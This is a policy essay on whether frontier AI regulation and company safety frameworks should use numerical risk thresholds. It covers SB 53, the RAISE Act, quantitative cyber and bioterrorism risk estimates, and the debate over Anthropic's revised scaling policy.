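SB 53's review process also suggests why there is a numerical threshold for computing power but not for the probability of catastrophe. Every year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that they will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify it. A count of computing operations does well on both criteria. Nobody can verify a probability of catastrophe in the same way, and the definition of catastrophic risk is not among those the department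 must review.

### Guidance in the United States and Britain

The United States has federal guidance but no federal statute of this kind. The main guidance is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), which companies use voluntarily. It expects organisations to determine their risk tolerance but does not prescribe one. The White House has rescinded the 2023 executive order that used computing power as a threshold. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted that President Trump signed an order that aimed to override state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. New York finalised its law anyway.

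Under the British guidance of 2023, observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold. The threshold can be a probability if everyone accepts the method of estimating it. The Seoul commitments also allow thresholds to be probabilities.

### Separate documents for legal duties

The new laws have led the two companies with the highest-scoring frameworks to each write a second framework. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced a Frontier Compliance Framework to cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, and said the company's Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Anthropic deals with SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in the compliance framework because it declined to adopt any statutory definition in the voluntary policy.

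OpenAI did much the same in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to show how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code. The new framework sets a much lower figure for severe harm than the company's Preparedness Framework because it uses California's numbers, 50 deaths and $1 billion. It also draws on the Code, which has counterparts to all of OpenAI's promises about estimating and accepting risk. Regulation seems to have moved OpenAI's public language from capabilities towards risk, but only as far as the Code required.

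A company has good reasons to keep a voluntary policy alongside its compliance framework. The policy can cover dangers that a statute leaves out, and the company can revise it as it learns. However, readers then have to work out which definition applies to which promise. Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies cannot quietly abandon their safety practices later, but that protection probably applies most directly to the compliance framework. Promises that appear only in the voluntary policy may be easier to drop.

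### Why regulators leave the number out

The best-documented reason is that legislators built on what companies were already doing. The findings in both state laws credit the major developers with having established frontier frameworks as "an industry best practice", and the operative sections require developers to publish a framework and follow it. No leading framework stated a tolerated probability, so laws modelled on those frameworks did not require one. The penalties may also discourage developers from stating one. New York can fine a company for failing to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general could enforce a limit of "no more than 1 in 10,000 a year" much more easily than a commitment to "acceptable levels".

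Regulators also have few people who could check an estimate. An earlier draft of SB 53 required annual audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols. A committee of the California State Assembly explained that the audits would start only in 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Neither the final version of SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), although California's expert working group had recommended third-party assessments. Checking whether a company followed its written procedures is much easier than checking its estimate that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. If legislators doubted that anyone could check procedures at scale, they had little reason to require checks of risk estimates. Anthropic (2026) has since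 proposed a federal framework that includes catastrophic-risk testing and the licensing of evaluators, which might eventually supply the missing expertise.

Politics is probably a reason as well, although none of these texts mentions it. Suppose SB 53 had allowed each developer a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an incident that kills 50 people. At that limit, the expected toll per developer would be 0.005 deaths per year, or one death every 200 years, but opponents would say the legislature had voted to let technology companies gamble with 50 lives. Using the word "material" instead of a number avoids that accusation. Aviation and nuclear regulators do publish numerical limits, so the political difficulty can be overcome, though this may be easier for a specialist agency than for elected politicians.

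Industry pressure played a part in New York, where companies objected to the ban on "unreasonable" risk. That ban contained no number, so their objection is better evidence that companies resist binding limits of any kind than that they resist quantified ones.

### Who should set the limit?

Many people think it is a mistake to let companies set the limit, whether or not anyone can estimate the risk well. A catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in the decision to release the model, while the company would have collected the revenue. Legislators, unlike companies, answer to those people at elections. A government can also bind every developer at once and cap their combined risk. Anthropic concedes part of this in its current policy, where it writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments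 are adequate.

A legitimate government may still lack the expertise to set risk thresholds, and its decisions may be influenced by a wish to attract AI companies or stay ahead of rival countries. These are good reasons for a government to take expert advice and publish its reasoning, but weaker reasons to let a company decide both what "acceptable" means and whether its own model qualifies, which is roughly what the EU Code permits. How much risk the public should bear is a political question, and it can be settled separately from the mostly technical question of how much risk a model poses.

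The survey by Schuett and colleagues gives some idea of what specialists think. The researchers invited 379 people, mostly from an expert network run by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements, grouped under 13 questions, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Selected average ratings follow.

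| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within thresholds | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions on release | 1.22 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
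| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts preferred that panels of companies, governments, academics, civil society and the people affected set thresholds. They strongly rejected letting companies set them alone, and they did not want governments to act alone either. They were neutral (−0.03) on governments setting outer bounds and companies setting their own thresholds within them.

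Respondents were lukewarm about making thresholds quantitative. Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest neutral share for any statement. They were evenly balanced, with an average of 0.00, on whether crossing a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule such as a ban on release, mainly because they did not trust current estimates. They leaned towards basing AI risk thresholds on limits from other industries (0.61), but leaned slightly more towards the worry that those limits may not carry over to AI (0.82).

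Private-sector participants were neutral (−0.08) on whether companies should derive their capability thresholds from risk thresholds, while other participants tended to agree (0.70). Only about a fifth of participants worked in the private sector, so the gap may not be typical of the industry. The survey also had no question on whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have nudged people towards favouring them. The survey predates the final EU Code and both state laws. One of the 45 participants in a public consultation held alongside it objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

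The same objection came up at the AI Action Summit in February 2025, where the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute brought together people from Google DeepMind, Meta, SaferAI, the EU AI Office and the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, participants pointed out that frontier models are new and constantly changing, that there is little data on past incidents, and that a general-purpose system can cause harm in so many ways that the risk is hard to estimate. Others answered that nuclear power was also new when discussion of its thresholds began.

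Participants agreed that any threshold involves a value judgement about how safe is safe enough, and some warned that a precise probability can hide this by making the choice look purely technical. That is a fair warning, but a word like "acceptable" hides the judgement at least as well, because it does not reveal what the judgement was. Some also warned against holding every kind of risk to the same standard when the evidence differs so much. Cybercrime is an established problem, while harm from models that act autonomously is much newer. A regulator could therefore set a numerical limit for losses from cybercrime first, and use a qualitative limit for loss of control until there was enough evidence to support a number.

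## Can catastrophic AI risk be estimated well enough to set a limit?

Specialists can quantify the risk of some AI catastrophes, but the upper end of a typical estimate is 30 to 200 times the lower end. A range that wide can show that a model would exceed a very strict limit or stay within a very loose one, but it is little help with limits in between. Koessler and colleagues, who favour risk thresholds, call the difficulty of estimating risk the key argument against using them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) gives the same reason for preferring capability thresholds.

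### Why the estimates are unreliable

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of thousands of fires. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, so estimates have to come from models and expert judgement. Records are poor even for cybercrime, which happens every day. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), a study led by SaferAI, found that attackers reveal little about their work and mostly mention their successes, while victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Analysts need data on failed attacks to calculate a success rate, and those data are rare.

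Attackers also adapt. The ransomware group Cl0p used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them, but now increasingly just steals them, so a model of its old method soon goes out of date. Defenders adapt too, but the SaferAI study leaves out new defences. Koessler and colleagues add that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on how many people want to cause harm and how capable they are.

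Analysts can only add up the risks from routes to disaster they have thought of. Murray and colleagues say that a wholly new kind of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach from theirs. This limitation matters most for loss of control, because researchers still poorly understand why AI systems fail.

Finally, companies mostly test what a model can do, whereas a risk threshold concerns the harm that follows. Two results from 2025 show how much the two can differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that by April, OpenAI's o3 model had matched a team of top virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. That summer, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. *How Well Did Superforecasters and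 Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 5.2% of those who could use language models as well as the internet completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could not rule out a modest benefit. Models have also improved since. Still, a prediction of the novices' success based on o3's test score would have been badly wrong.

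### How the errors combine

Suppose a company wants to keep the added risk of some defined harm below 0.01 events a year, or one a century. Its analysts expect two serious attempts a year. They think the model adds 0.1 to each attempt's chance of success, and that one success in ten would reach the defined harm. The added risk is

2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 a year

which is twice the limit. But each input is a guess. Suppose the analysts are 90% confident that each true value lies within a factor of 3 of their guess, so that the number of attempts is probably between 0.67 and 6 a year. Suppose also that the errors are independent and lognormal, meaning that they follow a bell curve on a scale where equal steps multiply instead of adding. Some errors will then cancel out, and the product is uncertain by a factor of

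3^√3 ≈ 6.7

instead of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The 90% range for the added risk runs from about 0.003 to 0.13 a year, and the limit of 0.01 falls inside it. On these assumptions there is a 27% chance that the company is within its limit. The analysts would have to know each input to within a factor of about 1.5 before the whole range lay above 0.01.

Assuming that the errors are independent is optimistic, because analysts who overestimate the number of attackers may also overestimate how skilled those attackers are. If all the errors went in the same direction, the range would widen to between 0.0007 and 0.54.

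The estimate would still be good enough for other limits, because whether an estimate is reliable enough depends partly on how far it is from the limit. If the errors are independent, the analysts could be more than 99% sure that the risk exceeds 0.001 a year, and about 98% sure that it is below 0.2.

The example also shows that a company setting a threshold must decide how sure it has to be, as well as choosing a probability and a severity. The company cannot release the model if it must be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.01, but it can if it has to stop only when it is 95% sure that the risk is above 0.01.

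### The grey zone

Anthropic was in a similar position, though it had no numerical limit. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3, its stricter third level of safeguards, because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping novices produce chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after much work, including a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

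Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, calls the gap between these two positions a "grey zone", where he expects companies to spend a long time. He helped devise the original idea of such policies, and now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious risk, but late enough for a campaign for worldwide action to have a realistic chance.

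Unclear evidence is a serious problem for any rule that waits for proof of danger, but less so for thresholds in general. Anthropic could act while the evidence was unclear because its policy required it to show that the risk was low, and it applied stricter safeguards when it could no longer show this. A quantified threshold could work the same way if it applied to the top of the estimated range.

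However, such a rule will also catch some harmless models. A company can probably accept that if the consequence is a better filter on dangerous questions, but a halt that lasts for years is much harder to accept.

### The case for estimating anyway

A company that states no risk tolerance still sets one through its safeguards. SaferAI's post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* illustrates this with a kind of conversation its staff often had. One person says that ASL-3 safeguards are too weak because of a scenario that could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that scenario at about 5% and, when asked, calls this acceptable because it would be hard to get much lower and doing nothing is at least as risky. Their disagreement about safeguards turns out to be about how much risk to accept, which no test of the model could settle.

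This shows that every release accepts some level of risk, but the company may not know what that level is. A developer with no idea whether the chance of catastrophe is 5% or 0.05% has still made a decision, but asking it for a number might only produce a guess.

Publishing a range, such as 0.05% to 5%, partly addresses this difficulty because it shows readers how uncertain the developer is. Numerical predictions are also much easier to refute than a prediction that damage will rise "significantly". Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded losses stay flat, its makers know they need to revise it.

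In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks, all from early 2025 or before, and found that none included a plan to quantify the company's estimates of risk. They wrote the essay for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI, but the views are their own.

Collman and colleagues mainly object that the frameworks guard against a list of known dangers and treat everything else as negligible. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough. They reply that only evidence of a low risk would justify leaving it out. They want companies to estimate their chance of failing to anticipate, detect or contain a dangerous capability, and to put a number on their uncertainty "even if that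 number is itself a guess".

A small calculation shows why the omission matters. Suppose a company has modelled every route to catastrophe it can think of, and the total risk comes to 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance that it has missed a route that carries a risk of 1 in 10 a year. The missing route adds

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year

or ten times the modelled total. Better modelling of the known routes would hardly change the result. However, someone who puts the chance of a missing route at 1 in 10,000 gets a total about a tenth as large, and there may be no evidence to say who is right. Collman and colleagues are right that leaving this term out amounts to setting it at zero, which is surely wrong. But a figure for it mostly records an opinion, and a regulator would struggle to enforce a limit that depended on it.

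SaferAI also argues that estimates improve with practice. It cites nuclear power, where early risk estimates were poor but exposed the methods to outside criticism.

### From a tolerated risk to a test

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, set out SaferAI's method for turning a tolerated probability into something a company can test:

1. The company states its risk tolerance. One example is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.
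2. It maps the steps that lead from a capability to the harm, and estimates each of them, usually by expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining probabilities from specialists. It might ask which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points.
3. It uses the results to set thresholds in pairs: a level of capability, and the strength of the safeguards that a model at that level must have.
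4. If it cannot make the safeguards strong enough, it puts development on hold.

Any two of the risk tolerance, the model's capability and the safeguards determine the third. In the earlier example of the invented company, attackers make two attempts a year, one success in ten reaches the defined harm, and the limit is 0.01. Without safeguards, the model may add at most 0.05 to an attempt's chance of success, because 2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.01. Safeguards must deny the model's help to half of the attackers if it adds 0.1, and to seven in eight if it adds 0.4.

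The figure of 0.05 is still uncertain because it depends on the same guesses about attackers and harm. But the company makes those guesses before it knows how a particular model scores, and others can examine them.

### What the first models found

The SaferAI cyber study applied this approach to nine kinds of attack. For each, it multiplied the number of attackers, the attacks that each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. For ransomware attacks by skilled gangs on small and medium-sized firms, with little or no help from AI, the estimate was

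10 gangs × 200 attacks × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The 6.4% is itself a product of nine steps, each with an estimated chance of success between 50% and 90%.

Murray and colleagues then asked cybersecurity experts how AI would change these figures. Of the 43 they approached, nine agreed to take part. The nine gave their best guesses with upper and lower bounds, discussed them in a workshop and then estimated again. This took so much work that the experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds.

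The simulated specialists also estimated the risk in the ransomware scenario, for comparison with the humans. With the best AI available in October 2025, the simulated panel's most likely figure was $103 million a year, with a 90% range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. The humans expected far larger increases in risk, in some cases more than ten times the simulated panel's. The two panels mostly agreed on the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, but disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower.

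The method also showed signs of being immature in other ways. One human expert, who had apparently overlooked the baseline, gave a figure three times lower. In two scenarios, AI seemed to reduce the risk, partly because the simulated specialists gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded the most expensive outcomes. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and suggest using the estimates to compare risks and set priorities.

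*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) modelled an epidemic started by one person or a very small group. The model has six inputs: how many people have the relevant education, what share could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, how many would try, how often an attack would cause an epidemic, and how many people would die. Righetti supposed that AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning. Without new safeguards, this raised the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

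Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed this work and made their own estimates, which put the rise at 0.1% to 0.6%.

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger panel of 46 experts to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, including one that starts with a laboratory accident. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. It was 1.25% if AI let half of all non-experts synthesise influenza. With that same capability, it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

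| Estimate | Source of the figures | Central value | Range | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly ransomware losses of smaller firms, with the AI of October 2025 | Simulated specialists | $103 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion | About 200 |
| Yearly chance of a lone-attacker epidemic, without AI help | Righetti | 0.15% | 0.02% to 1.4% | 70 |
| The same, with AI help | Righetti | 1.0% | 0.15% to 13% | About 85 |
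| The same, with AI help | Eleven reviewers | 0.6% | 0.1% to 3.3% | 33 |
| Chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 | 77 forecasters | 0.3% | 0.005% to 1% | 200 |

The first four ranges show how uncertain each estimate is, at 90% confidence. The last range shows how much forecasters disagree, and covers the middle half of the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected alongside the Active Site trial.

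Even ranges like these could show whether a model exceeds a strict limit. IAPS suggested 1 in 10,000 a year as an example of a limit on risk before safeguards. Righetti's central estimate is that AI adds about 85 in 10,000, and the reviewers' is about 50 in 10,000. Both would have to be too high by a factor of at least 50 for such a model to stay within the limit. If the limit were 1 in 100, the estimates would be too uncertain to show with any confidence whether the model had crossed it.

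### How good are the forecasters?

A narrow range is of little use if it misses the true value, which can happen even when estimators agree. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90% of language models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas human experts did not converge. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement may be weak evidence that they are right. The same doubt applies to SaferAI's simulated specialists, which disagreed with each other less than the humans did.

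The Active Site trial made it possible to check some forecasts against a result. Before the results came in, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with language models would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure of 5.2%. The virologists' median was 40% and the superforecasters' was 16%, so knowledge of the subject didn't help, although the groups were too small to be sure which was more accurate.

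In the earlier survey, most participants expected AI to match the top virologists on a test only after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025. The forecasters therefore underestimated how soon AI would do well on a test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. A company that made every estimate more pessimistic would correct the first error but make the second worse.

Parry and colleagues questioned the forecasters again after the trial, and 65 of the 77 replied. Their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their estimates were noticeably closer together. This is some evidence that practice helps. However, the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so some may have moved towards the group rather than the truth.

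### Inform, but not determine

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for having risk thresholds despite these difficulties. A common unit, such as expected deaths, lets a company allocate its safety effort consistently across cyberattacks, biological weapons and other dangers. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, and makes someone more likely to act on the estimate. A limit also leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a rule prescribing particular ones might soon be out of date.

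But they note that a limit has other problems besides the weakness of the estimates. People can use a general-purpose technology in so many ways that someone has to decide which effects count. Setting the limit also means deciding how much to value human lives, future generations and caution. And a limit gives companies a reason to report low estimates.

They conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the release would not be banned automatically, but the company might have to run further tests or tell its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. Likewise, if an estimate suggested that a capability threshold was too lax, the company could keep the threshold if it had good reasons to distrust the estimate, or if the capability brought large benefits.

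This fits the evidence from the first models, which are good enough to warn of a risk but seldom good enough to show whether it exceeds a limit when the two are close. The arrangement's weakness is that a company can nearly always find a reason to distrust an estimate with a hundredfold range. It would be safer if the company had to publish its reason or someone else had to accept it.

Koessler and colleagues would rely more on risk thresholds if estimates became more reliable, and they want companies and regulators to collect data on near misses and small-scale harm. Confirming a low estimate by waiting to see whether catastrophes occur would take far too long, so the evidence has to come from checking the estimate's inputs. For example, the forecasters have already predicted that 7% of novices with language models would succeed if Active Site repeated its trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.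 If forecasts like these were roughly right several times in a row, and separate teams reached similar estimates without seeing each other's figures, there would be a good case for letting a risk limit decide some releases. If the forecasts kept missing by a factor of five, companies would do better to rely on capability tests with wide safety margins.

Cybercrime will probably provide the first evidence of whether AI risk forecasts are accurate, because criminals cause losses every year and a bad forecast can prove wrong within months. Loss of control over AI has no comparable record of smaller events, so a binding limit on that risk would depend almost entirely on judgement.

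## Does a fixed limit distort the decisions it is meant to govern?

A fixed limit can distort decisions, and the best evidence comes from Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Before then, staff had felt pressure to conclude that models were still below the policy's thresholds. But Anthropic had defined most of those thresholds in words, and the pressure came from what the company would have to do if a model crossed one. The case is therefore stronger evidence against automatic consequences than against numerical thresholds.

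### What Anthropic gave up

Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. GovAI points out that version 3.0 reversed this. Anthropic now starts from its existing safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if others do or if it has a clear lead. Protection against theft by state-backed hackers used to be a requirement for more capable models and is now a recommendation for the whole industry.

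Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which it grades its own progress. It said it made the change because tests could not settle whether models had crossed its thresholds, governments had moved slowly, and one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. It could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

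Holden Karnofsky had pushed for the change since February 2025. He argues that the old commitments were harmful because they pressured staff to declare models safe, drew effort towards satisfying the letter of the rules, and could have forced a pause that mostly helped less careful rivals.

### Pressure to declare a model safe

Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required defences in that time without pausing, possibly for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have badly damaged the company, with little visible benefit to the public. He writes that he felt pressure not to make that declaration, although he does not think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

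A simple model shows how the pressure works. Suppose a company loses C if it declares that a model has crossed the line, through delays and extra safeguards. It loses L if it stays silent about a model that really has crossed, through accidents, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. If the company considers only its own costs, and believes there is a probability p that the model has crossed, it will declare when

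p × L > C, or p > C/L

Let L be $10 billion. If declaring only requires filters costing $1 billion, the company will declare once it is 10% sure. If declaring requires a pause costing $9 billion, the company will wait until it is 90% sure. This is consistent with Anthropic's decision to apply its ASL-3 safeguards, which had a manageable cost, without proof that they were necessary.

The ratio C/L is the same whether the threshold is stated as a number or in words. But the wording can affect p, because a vague threshold makes it easier for staff to persuade themselves that a model has not crossed it. With an exact numerical threshold, they would have to produce a lower score, perhaps by testing the model half-heartedly, which a colleague or an auditor could spot more easily.

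Anthropic responded by reducing C. It could also have let outsiders decide whether a model had exceeded the limit, so that pressure on its own staff mattered less. GovAI complains that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Version 3.0 required outside review only for an extremely capable model whose Risk Report had been heavily redacted. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request a review in other cases.

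Karnofsky replies that outside review is still experimental, and that suitable reviewers are hard to find because many have social or financial ties to Anthropic's staff. This is a real obstacle, but it is a reason to train and fund reviewers rather than leave the judgement with the company permanently.

### Working to the letter of a rule

People who have to meet a target often do so in ways that don't serve its purpose, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Karnofsky's main example is Anthropic's work to meet its ASL-3 security standard. The company put a lot of effort into limiting how fast data can leave its network, to make a model's enormous files harder to steal. He considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

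The rule's vagueness also contributed. Some staff thought the standard required Anthropic to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model, while others thought it excluded such employees. A more exact standard might still have led to the wrong priority, but staff would have known what they were trying to build.

The same policy also produced what Karnofsky regards as a partial success. He believes it made Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. Teams with different managers and priorities had to work together to build the filters into the products, deal with customers whose innocent requests were blocked, and decide who could have an exemption. A published requirement gave them a reason to put this work first. Karnofsky is unsure whether it deserved so much effort, but the episode suggests that a binding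 rule can focus an organisation as well as distract it.

He concludes that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable, and the Roadmap follows this principle. But a company that chooses its own achievable targets may choose easy ones. One early goal was to launch "moonshot" security research projects. Anthropic could meet this goal by starting the projects, whatever they went on to achieve. On 2 April, less than six weeks after publishing version 3.0, it reported that it had launched them, and it replaced the goal with more detailed ones.

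How far a company can reduce risk also has little to do with how much risk is tolerable. If the best safeguards a company can manage leave a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, it can meet every goal on its roadmap and still expose the public to that risk. Karnofsky accepts that his approach is incompatible with deriving a company's goals from a low absolute level of risk, which is what a risk threshold is meant to specify.

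### Helping less careful rivals

Karnofsky thinks that some developers not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by one company as an opportunity. While the evidence of danger is still ambiguous, a company that paused would look alarmist and might make later warnings less credible. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were racing ahead.

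A reader's comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) puts rough odds on the argument. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if the careful company develops powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival gets there first. Stopping then looks like a bad bet. But suppose also that a pause would raise the careful company's odds to 90% if it kept its lead, and that q is the chance of losing the lead. The overall chance of success with a pause is

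0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.6 × q = 0.9 − 0.3q

This exceeds 80% whenever q is less than one third. A pause of a few weeks might well meet that condition, but a pause of several years almost certainly would not. Karnofsky's objection is therefore much stronger against a rule that stops development until safeguards are ready, however long that takes, than against a short delay.

The calculation also depends on the company actually being more careful than its rivals, which every company may believe about itself. If they all believe it, they will all keep racing, even if each would prefer a slower race. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's racing leads others to race. Karnofsky doubts that the companies face a standard coordination problem, because he thinks some of them would not slow down even if the others did.

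A limit that applied to every developer would remove most of this difficulty within one country. GovAI concluded in its assessment that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed federal legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Karnofsky himself agrees that companies cannot be left to manage these risks alone.

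The old policy already had an exception for careless rivals. Its first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic had used this exception, it would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

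Karnofsky expected that using the clause would not alarm the public and would only teach other companies that they could drop inconvenient commitments. GovAI adds that the clause gave Anthropic an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. Version 3.0 keeps that incentive, because Anthropic can still justify a release partly by comparing itself with competitors. But Anthropic's board and the Trust must now approve any Risk Report that relies on such a comparison.

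### Whether the promise ever bound Anthropic

Many people had understood the old policy as a firm promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. When someone complained that an early version did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that its conditions for pausing were "very clear". Hubinger maintains that he was describing the conditions and did not promise that they would never change.

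Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, collects these exchanges and concludes that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, argues that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation.

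Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agrees that the policy played some role in recruitment, and that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound more ironclad than they should have. But he rejects the suggestion that the commitments were a substitute for regulation, saying the aim was to show that such rules worked so that governments could adopt them.

Hardly any of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the policy simply because it had promised to. Habryka calls the policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic should never have published it. He also thinks people who break promises should be held to account even when they are right to break them. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance instead of quietly ignoring the policy later.

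The policy had always said that Anthropic could revise it. Habryka argues that the company would therefore pause only if its leaders thought a pause was a good idea, because otherwise they would change the policy. Karnofsky answers that revising it was far from easy and took him about a year. Both points seem right. A rule that takes a year to change can prevent a hasty release, but it cannot stop leaders who have time to reconsider and still want to go ahead.

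The main deterrent to revision was the prospect of public anger. Karnofsky objects to the assumption that loosening a commitment is bad in itself, and would rather people judged each change on its merits. Mowshowitz replies that this anger was the enforcement mechanism. If nobody minds when a company withdraws a voluntary commitment, the commitment has very little force. A numerical threshold would not have prevented the revision either. A company can change 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 as freely as it can change "acceptable", although more readers would notice the change in the number.

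GovAI researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0, mainly because they thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They warmed to it as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also valued the new reports, which cover some models Anthropic uses only internally.

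They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without adding the reports. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it released models above a certain capability. Such commitments would have been easy to keep and check, so Anthropic had options besides a pause of unknown length and a list of non-binding goals.

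### Numbers and consequences

The argument over version 3.0 conflates whether a threshold has a number with whether crossing it forces the company to act. Both numerical and non-numerical thresholds exist in forms that force action and forms that don't.

| | Crossing the line forces a set response | Crossing the line mainly informs a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Anthropic, 2023: stricter safeguards for a model that passes half the autonomy tasks | Anthropic, 2026: AI progress at double the normal pace |
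| Words | Anthropic, 2025: a written case that risks are acceptable, for a model that can do an entry-level researcher's work | Google DeepMind: exploratory levels for misalignment |

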